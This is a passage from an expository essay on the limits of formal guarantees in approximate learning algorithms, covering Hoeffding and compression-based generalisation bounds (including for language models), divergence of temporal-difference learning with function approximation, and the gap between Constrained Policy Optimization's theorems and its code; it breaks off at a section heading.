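# Limits of formal guarantees in approximate learning algorithms

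## What a formal guarantee is and what an approximation changes

Many machine-learning algorithms come with a *formal guarantee*, a theorem that if stated conditions hold, the algorithm's output will have a stated property, often with a stated probability. For example, a theorem might guarantee that a controller which learns by trial and error will keep its energy use under a limit, or that a forecast interval will contain the true value nine times in ten.

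The theorem is usually about an *idealised algorithm*, which takes exact steps with exact quantities. Computers run a *practical algorithm*, which estimates averages that can't be computed, takes shortcuts where the exact step would be too slow, and rounds numbers throughout. These approximations are mostly sensible, and many practical algorithms work very well. But the proof is about the idealised algorithm, so someone has to check whether its conclusion also holds for the practical one.

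### The parts of a guarantee

A spam filter makes a simple first case. A developer fits the filter on *training data* and then counts its mistakes on *held-out data*, which nobody used to train the filter or to choose it over other filters. Suppose it gets 80 of 1,000 held-out messages wrong, an error rate of 8%. What is its error rate on all the messages it might meet? An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives an upper limit. With probability at least 1 − δ,

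true error ≤ observed error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of held-out messages. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the added term is 0.039, so the limit is 11.9%.

The conditions here are that the held-out messages are independent draws from one distribution (no message carries information about the others), that future messages come from the same distribution, and that the developer chose the filter before looking at the held-out messages. Some guarantees in later sections need only exchangeability, a weaker condition under which the order of the data carries no information. The algorithm is to count, divide and add, and the conclusion is the upper limit. The 5% probability of failure is over the draw of the held-out messages. If many developers each drew a fresh set, at most about one in twenty would get a limit that is too low. A valid limit can still be useless. With a single held-out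 message, the formula gives a limit above 100%, a *vacuous bound*, which is true of every filter.

If one of a theorem's conditions fails, the conclusion may still be true, and often is, but the theorem no longer gives any reason to believe it.

### Vocabulary for algorithms that act

Several later examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and observing the results. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, set out the standard model. At each step the program observes a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps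 away counts about 35% as much as one now. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total from there on,

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ].

If no reward exceeds 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

A *cost* has the same form as a reward but measures something to keep small, such as collisions or fuel use. In a constrained problem, the program looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit.

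Later sections also need a way to measure how far apart two policies are, or any two probability distributions. The usual choice is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler):

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x)/Q(x) ).

The KL divergence between two distributions is never negative, and it is zero only when they are equal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) uses this fact to show that fitting observed choices recovers the policy behind them. KL divergence is not an ordinary distance, because swapping the distributions can change its value. Let P choose left or right with equal probability, and let Q choose left 90% of the time. Then KL(P‖Q) is about 0.51 and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.37. If Q never takes an action that P sometimes takes, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, while KL(Q‖P) can still be small.

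### Value learning, with a table and without one

Under a fixed policy, the value of a state equals the expected reward there plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Value learning estimates these values by turning the equation into an update, in which the program replaces its estimate for a state with the reward plus γ times its current estimate for the next state. Researchers call this use of one estimate to correct another *bootstrapping*.

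Repeated updates converge to the true values if the program keeps a table with one entry per state and updates every entry in each sweep. Belomestny and colleagues prove this by applying the update to two different tables. The new difference at any state is γ times an average of the old differences at the next states, so the largest difference shrinks by at least the factor γ. One of the tables can be the true values, which the update leaves unchanged, so the other table's error shrinks by at least that factor on every sweep. At γ = 0.9, an initial error of 20 falls below 7 after ten sweeps and to about 0.1 or less after fifty.

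The table can be very large. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, applied value learning to Tetris, whose board has 200 squares, each full or empty. In principle, that allows more than 10⁶⁰ patterns. No program can store a table that large, so programs instead compute each state's value from a formula with far fewer adjustable numbers. This is called *function approximation*, and a neural network is one such formula. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists practical pitfalls, including the assumption that convergence with a table transfers to neural networks.

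Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also gave an example of how badly the transfer can fail. It has two states, A, which always leads to B, and B, which leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The program stores a single number w and estimates the value of A as w and the value of B as 2w. Both estimates are exactly right when w = 0.

Now set γ = 0.9 and update only at A. The target for A is 0 + 0.9 × 2w, so the update is

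w ← 1.8w.

If w starts at 10, A's estimate is 10 and B's is 20, so the program raises A's estimate to 18. But B's estimate depends on the same w and rises to 36, so the next target for A is 32.4. After ten updates, w is about 3,570. Smaller steps only slow this growth. A program that moves a tenth of the way to the target multiplies w by 1.08 each time and needs 77 updates to get as far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) works through this one-state version and shows that w diverges for any discount factor γ above one half. The original version updates both states together by least squares, which multiplies w by 1.2γ each time, so w still diverges when γ is above 5/6.

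### Which condition was lost

There is a theorem for formulas like this one. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, consider formulas that are linear in their adjustable numbers, as w and 2w are. Their conditions are that

- the process has one long-run distribution over states, and every state has a positive share in it;
- the features (here the multipliers 1 and 2) are not redundant;
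- the step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite;
- the states arrive in the order in which the process visits them.

The conclusion is that the estimates converge with probability 1 to a limit whose error is at most a known multiple of the smallest error the formula could achieve. For the simplest version of the algorithm at γ = 0.9, that multiple is 10.

The example breaks the condition on where the states come from. In units of the step size, an update at A pushes w up by 0.8w and an update at B pushes it down by 0.4w, so w shrinks on average as long as fewer than a third of the updates happen at A. The process spends nearly all its time at B, but the program took all its data from A, so every update pushed w up.

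The example also breaks the first condition, because the process never returns to A and so A has no long-run share. If B instead leads back to A one time in ten, A's long-run share is 1/11, every condition can hold, and a program that follows the process converges to w = 0. A program that updates only at A still multiplies w by 1.8.

Divergence requires a combination of conditions. With a table, updating only at A sets A's entry to 0.9 times B's entry and then changes nothing further, so the answer may be wrong but stays bounded. *TD Convergence* (2023) traces the divergence to the larger feature at B, the state whose estimate serves as the target. If the two features are swapped, the update at A becomes w ← 0.45w, and w no longer diverges. Textbooks such as *Learning to Play* (2026) still teach the general pattern as the "deadly triad" of function approximation, bootstrapping, and *off-policy*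 data, meaning data from a different policy than the one the program is evaluating.

The numbers 1 and 2 in this example are contrived, but the mechanism that causes the divergence is not. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe the linear examples of divergence as typically contrived. However, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* works through the same two states with 99% of the data at A, denies that the construction is pathological, and points to the same phenomenon with neural networks. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also show that for any sampling distribution other than the long-run one, there is some process and some linear formula for which the algorithm diverges.

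Changing the algorithm can sometimes restore a guarantee. Researchers developed gradient-corrected methods for this combination. According to *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one of these methods, GTD, is slow, while a related method, TDC, converges and is nearly as fast as the ordinary update.

### Three places where a guarantee can lapse

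The w example lost its guarantee because the actual data differed from the assumed data. The spam filter can lose its guarantee for the same reason if spammers change their wording after the developer collects the held-out messages. There are two other ways to lose a guarantee.

The practical version of an algorithm can differ only slightly from the idealised one. Convergence proofs need step sizes that shrink with a count. Early proofs count the visits to each state separately, while most programs count total steps because it is simpler. *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks* (Antrobius and Zhang, 2026) examines how using the total count affects a method for problems that use the average reward per step instead of a discounted total. Wan and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2021, presented it with the total count in their main text but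 proved convergence with the per-state count in their appendix. For discounted problems, nobody knows of a case where using the total count does harm. For average reward, Antrobius and Zhang constructed a case where the total-count version diverges. Whether it diverges depends on a setting η, the relative speed at which the program learns the average reward. Small values of η are safe, but as η rises, stability can disappear and then return, so finding that a low and a high value are both stable doesn't show that the values between them are.

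The remaining gap is between real-number mathematics and computer arithmetic. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) proves that two classic value-learning algorithms converge, in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify line by line. This checking is useful because some published convergence proofs, which Zhang lists, turned out to be wrong or incomplete. But the verified theorems are about real numbers with unlimited digits, and Lean labels several of the definitions "noncomputable", meaning that it produces no program from them. A program that adds 0.00000001 to 1 in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gets exactly 1. Step sizes whose sum is infinite in the mathematics can therefore eventually become too small to change the values a program stores.

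It is hard to tell from a theorem's statement which conditions matter. Zhang's theorems require step sizes of the form 1/(t+2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1, a range Zhang calls an artifact of the proof technique. The per-state count also looked like a convenience, and it seems to be one for discounted problems.

### Silent failure

The divergence of w is at least easy to see, because the estimate exceeds any plausible value within a few updates and becomes too large for standard 64-bit arithmetic after about 1,200.

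Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of the deep Q-network, a value-learning program built on a neural network, on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. With the simplest update rule, 61% of runs produced estimates above that limit. Estimates often grew past a million and then usually fell back below 100, and none became infinite. This is evidence that a program can still be useful after losing its guarantee. However, anyone who looked only at the end of training would have missed most of the excessive estimates. The researchers found them because they knew the limit and recorded the largest estimate throughout training. This check could only detect estimates above 100, so it would have missed an estimate of 60 for a state whose true value was 5.

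A *silent failure* is a case in which the guarantee no longer holds and neither the output nor the usual training measurements show it. This happens in the two-state example when γ is exactly 0.5 and the program again updates only at A. The target for A is then 0.5 × 2w = w, so w keeps its starting value. If that value is 10, the program reports 10 for A and 20 for B, although both true values are zero. The gap between estimate and target, which most people would monitor, is zero at every update, so it doesn't show the error.

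The spam filter's guarantee can also fail without warning. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 worthless filters, each of which flips a coin for every message, and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes on the 1,000 held-out messages. That filter's true error rate is 50%, but it will show about 45% on those messages. The formula adds 3.9 points, so the program prints a false upper limit of about 49%. The program doesn't check whether the developer had already used those messages to pick the filter, because its formula takes only the number of mistakes, the number of messages and δ.

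The following sections explain how to check the theorem itself and then how to compare it with the code for trust-region methods, constraints enforced through penalties, and approximate inference. They then cover the conditions on data and deployment, the machine's arithmetic, and attacks that look for cases where a guarantee fails, followed by how to decide how far to rely on the algorithm.

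## Reading the theorem: what is promised and how large the number is

A guarantee can hold for the practical algorithm and still promise much less than people assume. Short summaries such as "the method converges" or "the error is bounded" leave out most of what matters, so it helps to read the theorem itself with some questions in mind:

- Does the conclusion hold on average or with high probability? Suppose training produces a model with 1% error 95 times in 100 and a model with 81% error the other five times. The expected error is 5%, but one user in twenty gets a useless model. Some guarantees hold only on average over a whole training run, or on average over all users and not for each group.
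- Does it hold after a finite number of steps or only in the limit? Hoeffding's inequality gives a number for any amount of data. A theorem that estimates converge with probability 1 gives no error for a program that stops after a million updates.
- Which model is the theorem about? It may be a rounded, smoothed or randomised version of the one that people use.
- What quantity does it limit? Error on new documents is different from error on the next word of old ones.
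- What number comes out when real values go in, and would guessing do as well?

*Generalisation bounds*, which limit a model's error on new data, are a good place to practise, because anyone can put in the numbers.

### Counting the models

The spam filter's upper limit assumed that the developer chose the filter before looking at the messages. Training data can't meet that condition, since the point of training is to choose a model that does well on it. The simplest repair is to count the models that training could have chosen. Call the set of them H and their number |H|. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

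true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

where n is the number of training examples. The proof is short. For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than t to exp(−2nt²). The chance that this happens to at least one of |H| models is at most |H| times as large. Setting |H| exp(−2nt²) equal to δ and solving for t gives the added term. The limit holds for all the models at once, so it holds for whichever one training picks, by whatever method.

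This would have helped the developer who kept the best of 1,000 coin-flipping filters. With |H| = 1,000 and n = 1,000, the added term rises from 3.9 to 7.0 percentage points. The upper limit on the error rate becomes about 52%, which holds because the filter's true error rate is 50%.

A neural network with a million adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. If the network is trained on 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 15, which means that the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 1,500%. A million parameters is tiny by current standards, but with 50,000 examples the added term already reaches 100% at about 4,500 parameters of this size.

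### Short descriptions

The count doesn't have to treat all models alike. Before seeing the data, the developer can fix a code that gives some models short descriptions and others long ones, and then allot more of the allowed failure probability to the models with short descriptions. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, write this with a *prior* P(h), a weight for each model h, where the weights sum to at most 1:

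true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

With equal weights, this is the earlier formula. For a model that takes C bits to describe, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where the small second part is needed because the length is not fixed in advance. A model with a 5,000-bit description, about as long as 600 characters of plain text, gets an added term of about 0.19 with the same 50,000 examples. If its training error is 3%, its true error is at most 22%, which is informative in a ten-class problem, where guessing gives an error of 90%.

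*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea to models with random parameters. The developer fixes a prior distribution P before seeing the data, and training produces a second distribution Q. The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) replaces ln(1/P(h)), and the two are equal when Q puts all its weight on one model. When Q spreads its weight over several models, the guarantee bounds the average error of models drawn from Q and doesn't cover any single one of them.

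A compression bound, likewise, covers only the compressed model. Suppose a developer compresses the million-parameter network to 5,000 bits. The formula uses the compressed network's training error and size to give a limit on that network's error. The original still takes 32 million bits to describe, so its limit is still about 1,500%. The original's error is at most the compressed network's error plus the rate at which the two networks disagree on new data, so the developer would need to know that rate to apply the result to the original. The rate can be large after heavy compression.

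A developer who can spare some data can get a small number much more easily by testing the finished model once on held-out examples. With 10,000 examples, the added term is √( ln 20 / 20,000 ), or about 0.012. The term doesn't depend on the number of parameters, and the guarantee is about the model in use. Comparing 1,000 models on the same examples raises the term only to 0.022, provided the developer fixed the list of models beforehand.

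### Why counting fails for neural networks

Many researchers care about generalisation bounds less as certificates than as explanations of why neural networks do well on new data. Counting looked hopeless for that purpose by 2017, when Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that the networks people use in practice can easily fit random data. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) credits this result with renewing interest in the problem. A network that fits images with random labels from ten classes has a training error near zero, but its error on new images is 90%, since nobody can predict random labels. If the term that a bound adds to the training error depends only on the kind of network and the amount of data, it must therefore be at least about 0.9. The term is just as large when the network trains on real labels and does well.

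One response is to count only the models that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that this can fail too. They examine proofs based on *uniform convergence*, which require training error and true error to be close for every model in a set at once. They constructed problems in which gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters step by step to reduce error, reaches a true error below some small ε. On these problems, uniform convergence gives no guarantee better than 1 − ε, even when the set contains only the classifiers that gradient descent outputs.

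In the linear example, each input combines a signal with a lot of noise. Reversing the noise in every training example gives a second dataset that is as likely as the first, but the classifier trained on the first gets nearly all of the second wrong. The classifier does well on new data, but a uniform convergence bound must also cover its high error on the second dataset.

These are constructed problems, so they show that the method can fail, not that it always does. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), which covers the argument at greater length, adds that uniform convergence may still work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters.

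### Bounds for language models

Despite all this, researchers have computed several non-vacuous bounds for language models since 2023. These bounds differ a lot in what they guarantee.

Language models predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. The loss has no upper limit, because p can be arbitrarily close to zero, but the formulas require one. Researchers therefore mix a little random guessing into the model's predictions, and the guarantee applies to this smoothed model.

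Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds, using GPT-2's smallest architecture, with 124 million parameters. They trained a version with far fewer adjustable numbers, rounded those numbers to a few levels, and proved that its loss on new documents is at most 12.12 bits per token. Its measured loss was 10.53 bits. A normally trained version had a measured loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was a vacuous 70.76. A loss of 4.35 bits means the normal model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 20, while the 12.12-bit guarantee for the compressed model corresponds to about 1 in 4,450. The compressed model often writes ungrammatical text, so nobody would want to use it.

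Documents are independent draws, but there are far fewer documents than tokens. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) used an inequality that allows each token to depend on the ones before it, so n could be the number of tokens. This let them bound Meta's LLaMA2 models after only rounding them to two bits per weight, and the rounded models can still write good text. On a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bounds for the 7-billion-parameter model were 4.28 bits and, for how often its top choice of token is wrong, 47.5%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they were 6.39 bits and 58.3%. Random guessing gives 14.97 bits and 99.99%.

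The larger model has the lower training loss, but its bound is worse because its description is longer. At two bits per weight, the formula adds roughly 6 percentage points to the smaller model's error and 20 to the larger one's, so the difference between their bounds mostly reflects their sizes.

The guarantee also changed. The token-level bound limits the average loss when the text before each position in the dataset stays fixed and only the next token is drawn afresh. It doesn't cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues state this plainly, but argue that the average loss is still informative because many contexts have many plausible next tokens. They also estimated this loss for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. For some uses, this is the right guarantee. Biologists often design antibodies by changing parts of known sequences, so those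 sequences are the contexts that matter to them.

Non-vacuous here means better than random guessing, which is a weak requirement. In the same work, a table of token frequencies that ignores context got a bound of 11.3 bits, lower than the 12.12 bits for the first compressed GPT-2, although the two bounds limit different quantities. A rounded GPT-2 got 7.6 bits, so its bound reflects some use of context.

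Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level approach by replacing the loss's worst-case range with how much the loss actually varies. In their typical example, with three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, the gap is at most about 2.6 bits and the training loss is about 2.9 bits. The guaranteed loss is therefore nearly twice the training loss, but far below the 15.6 bits of random guessing. They also computed bounds for Pythia, a family of open models, with parameters rounded to four bits each, but dropped the 12-billion-parameter model because rounding degraded it too much. The guarantee applies to smoothed, rounded models on training contexts. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the quality of generated text may matter more than this loss.

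A bound can also become vacuous when the sample shrinks. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its complexity measure on a model's active internal features instead of its parameters. With a calibration set of 200,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits, just under the value for guessing. With 32,000, it rises to 20.11 bits, which is above that value.

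Another option is to keep the parameters fixed and tune only the prompt. But *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the number of possible prompts can make bounds vacuous when examples are few. For a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000, the term this adds to the bound is above 1 with 100 examples and about 0.10 with 10,000. A prior that favours plausible prompts can reduce this term.

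### A bound close to the measured accuracy

The most usable numbers so far come from Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on four kinds of task where a program can check the answer: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. For each kind, they trained a teacher model in a fairly standard way. They then trained a student model to imitate the teacher, adjusting only 3,984 numbers and rounding each to one of five values.

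The students' descriptions were between 3,426 and 7,987 bits long. Zhu and colleagues tried ten rounding schemes and added four bits to every description to account for the choice. The developer with 1,000 filters left out this kind of correction. For mathematics, the description is 7,726 bits long and there are 456,285 training questions. At δ = 0.05, the formula subtracts about 8.6 points from the student's accuracy, and another 2.2 because Zhu and colleagues scored only a random 4,096 of the questions. Across the four tasks, the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the accuracy of the model before fine-tuning.

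The guarantee applies to the student, which keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and only for questions from the same distribution as the training questions. The proof also assumes that the original Qwen model was fixed before anyone drew the training questions, which is why the description covers only the changes made in fine-tuning. Many of the questions come from public datasets, and if Qwen had already trained on some of them, this condition would fail without changing the calculated bound.

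Zhu and colleagues also prove a theorem for questions that played no part in choosing the model. It is the held-out test with an allowance for the randomness in the model's answers. They use it to test students on a different kind of task, but it holds for any distribution, so the teacher could have the same guarantee. The formula does not include the description length. With 4,096 held-out questions and 64 sampled answers to each, it subtracts about 2.4 points instead of 10.9.

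### Whether loose bounds are still useful

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) describes the usual defence of vacuous bounds, which is that the constants are crude and the real purpose is to identify what matters for generalisation or to inspire new algorithms. This is reasonable in principle, because a bound that is a hundred times too large could still rank two networks correctly.

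Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* by training more than 10,000 image networks, including repeats. They varied seven training choices, such as depth, width and batch size, with three values of each. They then checked whether 40 measures, many taken from bounds, ranked the networks by the gap between training and test error.

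Measures of sharpness, meaning how easily small changes to the parameters spoil the network's fit, did best overall. One of them had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gap, so it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. But a well-known bound based on the size of each layer's largest effect on its input had a correlation of −0.54, so in about three pairs out of four, the network with the smaller bound had the larger gap. Networks with fewer parameters also tended to have larger gaps, contrary to what parameter counts would predict.

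A measure can predict well on average and still fail badly in some cases. Dziugaite and colleagues compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments and looked at each measure's worst case. For every measure, they found some change to the training set-up whose effect it predicted in the wrong direction every time. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but all of them had difficulty with changes in width and depth. So a loose bound may be a fair guide to one kind of decision and a bad guide to another, and you can't tell which from its formula.

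Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence that bounds can guide design. They needed a very small student model to get a good bound, so they trained it by imitation. On mathematics, this gave about 10% higher training rewards than training an equally small model directly.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no formula can be tight everywhere if it uses only the training data, the trained model and the set of possible models. Suppose that the models can label a collection of inputs in every possible way, that training covers half of the inputs, and that the trained model fits that half perfectly. If the learning method happened to favour the correct labelling, the true error is zero. If it guessed the other half, the true error is about a quarter. The formula gives the same number in both cases, so it must be off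 by at least an eighth in one of them. The paper also shows that such failures affect a large share of the combinations of learning method and data.

Knowing the learning method helps, but Gastpar and colleagues also prove that if a method learns certain rich families of problems well, no bound for it can be tight on every data distribution. They recommend that authors state which distributions or methods their bound is meant for. These results don't show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network, and Gastpar and colleagues accept that one can check this by computing the bound.

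The theorem does not apply to held-out data, because that data adds new information. Gastpar and colleagues object that testing on it only measures error and does little to explain why a method works. That is a good reason for theorists to keep looking for better bounds, but a user who wants to know one model's error rate needs the measurement. With 10,000 held-out examples, the upper limit on that rate is only about one percentage point above the observed error.

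## Comparing the proved algorithm with the code: trust-region methods

A theorem can put a useful bound on the right quantity but apply only to an algorithm that nobody runs. Readers can check for this by comparing each step of the proved algorithm with the matching step of the code and, wherever they differ, working out how the proof relies on the original step.

Trust-region methods suit this comparison because their developers describe most of the differences themselves. These methods improve a policy in small steps, keeping each new policy close to the one before. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), Schulman, Levine and colleagues describe a procedure with guaranteed improvement at every step, then make several approximations to get a practical algorithm, TRPO. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues present CPO, which extends the approach to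 problems with safety limits.

### The problem and its surrogate

If J(π) is the expected discounted reward of a policy π and C(π) is its expected discounted cost, a constrained decision problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

In one of CPO's test tasks, a simulated robot earns reward by running around a large circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends outside a central strip. For the larger robots, the limit d is 10. Because C is an average, a policy that incurs no cost in 19 out of 20 runs and a cost of 200 in the other would meet this limit.

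The program has data only from its current policy π, but it has to judge a new policy π′ before running it. There is an exact formula for the difference in cost. It uses the *advantage* A(s, a), which is the extra cost to expect from taking action a in state s and then following π, compared with following π throughout:

C(π′) − C(π) = E[ A(s, a) ] / (1 − γ).

Both the actions and the states in this average come from π′. The program can calculate how often π′ would take each action in a sampled state, but not how often π′ would reach that state, so it uses the states that π reached. This gives the surrogate for cost, and the surrogate for reward is built the same way.

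The surrogate can underestimate the cost of a new policy. Suppose a robot steps onto a ledge with probability 0.1 and, once there, runs instead of walking with probability 0.1. Running on the ledge costs 1, so the expected cost, ignoring discounting, is 0.01. A new policy that doubles both probabilities has a true cost of 0.04, but the surrogate gives 0.03 because it counts the extra running only at the old rate of visits to the ledge. If the limit were 0.03, the program would accept this policy even though its true cost is a third over the limit. When both probabilities rise only to 0.11, the surrogate gives 0.0120 and the true cost is 0.0121. These methods take small steps to keep this error small.

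Achiam and colleagues prove that the surrogate's error is at most

2γε/(1 − γ)² × (average total variation between π′ and π).

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, here averaged over the states that π visits. The number ε is the largest expected advantage, in absolute value, that π′ has in any one state. Total variation is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality, so the limit can be written in terms of KL divergence.

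Among the policies whose surrogate cost plus its worst-case error is within the limit d, the resulting update picks the one with the highest surrogate reward minus its own worst-case error. If the first policy meets the limit, this update guarantees that every later one does too and that the reward never falls. But Achiam and colleagues don't use it, because it "will take too-small steps in practice".

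### What the fixed trust region leaves of the guarantee

CPO drops both error terms and instead requires the average KL divergence between the new and old policies to be at most a fixed δ. The policies within that distance are the trust region. A theorem still covers this version of the update, but it is weaker:

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

The reward can also fall by up to a similar amount. So the guarantee of meeting the limit becomes a guarantee of not exceeding it by more than a slack that is easy to calculate.

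The experiments used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, so the slack is about 5,629ε. If each step costs between 0 and 1, no policy's total cost can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 200. With d = 10, the bound reaches 200 when ε is 0.034, and any larger ε makes it vacuous. A single state in which one action from the new policy changes the expected future cost by more than 0.034 is enough to do this, and in the circle task a wrong move can cost several units.

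To get a slack of 1 when ε is 1, δ would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 30 million times smaller than the value in the experiments. For small steps, KL divergence grows with the square of the step size, so the steps would be about 5,600 times shorter. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic because it holds ε fixed. If ε is 1 at the original step size and shrinks in proportion to the step, steps 75 times shorter are enough. However, the program never computes ε, and a limit on the average KL divergence allows a large change in a rarely visited state.

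Most of the slack comes from the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the same formula gives about 13ε.

### The other replacements

The weaker theorem is still about exact quantities. The code makes six more changes, and the bound has no term for any of them.

Because the program can't search every neural network in the trust region, it replaces the surrogates for reward and cost with linear approximations around the current parameters, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. These approximations are accurate for small enough steps, but the solution satisfies the approximate constraints, while the theorem is about the actual ones.

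Solving even this simpler problem exactly would mean inverting a matrix with a row and a column for each parameter. The humanoid robot's policy network has about 9,000 parameters, so its matrix has about 81 million entries. CPO instead uses conjugate gradients, which repeatedly improves an approximate answer without inverting the matrix. This makes the direction of the step slightly wrong, but it is probably one of the less harmful changes because the program checks the step's length afterwards.

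Estimating the advantages is a bigger problem. The theorem uses exact averages of exact advantages, while the program estimates them from 50,000 or 100,000 steps of experience and a second neural network, the *value network*, which predicts future costs. For the humanoid, 50,000 steps can be as few as 50 runs, and the program uses the average cost of those runs to estimate how much room it has under the limit. The advantage estimates blend observed costs with the value network's predictions, and a setting λ, which does not appear in the theorem, controls the blend. With λ = 1, which relies on the observed costs, Achiam and colleagues found that the program greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient for the more complex robots and took unsafe steps. They chose λ = 0.5 after trying three values.

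In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured how poor such estimates can be. They compared gradients from the usual 2,000 steps of experience with a near-exact gradient from ten million. For TRPO and a related method, PPO, the two often pointed in quite different directions, and occasionally had zero or negative correlation. On one task, the value network was off by about 50%. Later in training, changes that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. CPO's batches were 25 to 50 times larger, so its estimates were presumably better. The agents in the 2018 study kept improving despite these errors, and nobody has fully explained why.

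Cost estimates tend to be too low, which is the dangerous direction. Suppose two actions both have a true expected cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. A program that picks the lower estimate will see 8 three times out of four and 12 the rest of the time, for an average of 9. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025), Gao, Ding and colleagues argue that the same thing happens when a program changes its policy to reduce an estimated cost. They compared value networks' predictions with the average cost over 1,000 episodes and found that the predictions were consistently too low in both CPO and a penalty-based method. An unsafe policy can therefore look safe in the program's own cost estimates.

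Their remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It greatly reduced violations in their tests. Adding a constant to every estimate worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. MICE's violation bound is CPO's bound minus the expected total of the extra cost. This bound still contains the (1 − γ)² term, and its proof assumes exact averages, so it leaves out the estimation error that MICE addresses. Gao and colleagues also prove that their cost estimates converge, but only for a finite problem with a table of values.

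CPO shortens its proposed step until the estimated cost is within the limit and the estimated KL divergence is at most δ. This *line search* catches errors in the straight-line approximation, but it can't catch errors in the data because it uses the same data that produced the step.

Sometimes a policy still exceeds the cost limit, and no policy in the trust region appears to meet it. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that reduces the estimated cost fastest. The violation bound doesn't cover this recovery step because it assumes that the trust region contains a policy whose surrogate cost is within the limit.

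Recovery can also trap a policy at a low reward. In *SB-TRPO* (2025), Wagner, Kanwar and Ong give an example with a cost limit of zero. The best policy enters a second state and takes a safe, rewarding action there, but another action in that state can incur a cost. CPO's updates can never raise the probability of entering the second state, because that would raise the cost. If that probability starts at 0.2, the policy will never earn more than a fifth of the best possible reward.

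The last change is meant to make up for the others. On most tasks, the program adds a margin to the cost, and the size of the margin depends on the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The margin is never negative, so a policy that meets the limit with it also meets the limit without it. Adding the margin sacrifices some reward. It doesn't restore the original guarantee, because it comes from a learned predictor and is unrelated to the slack of 5,629ε.

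### How well CPO works

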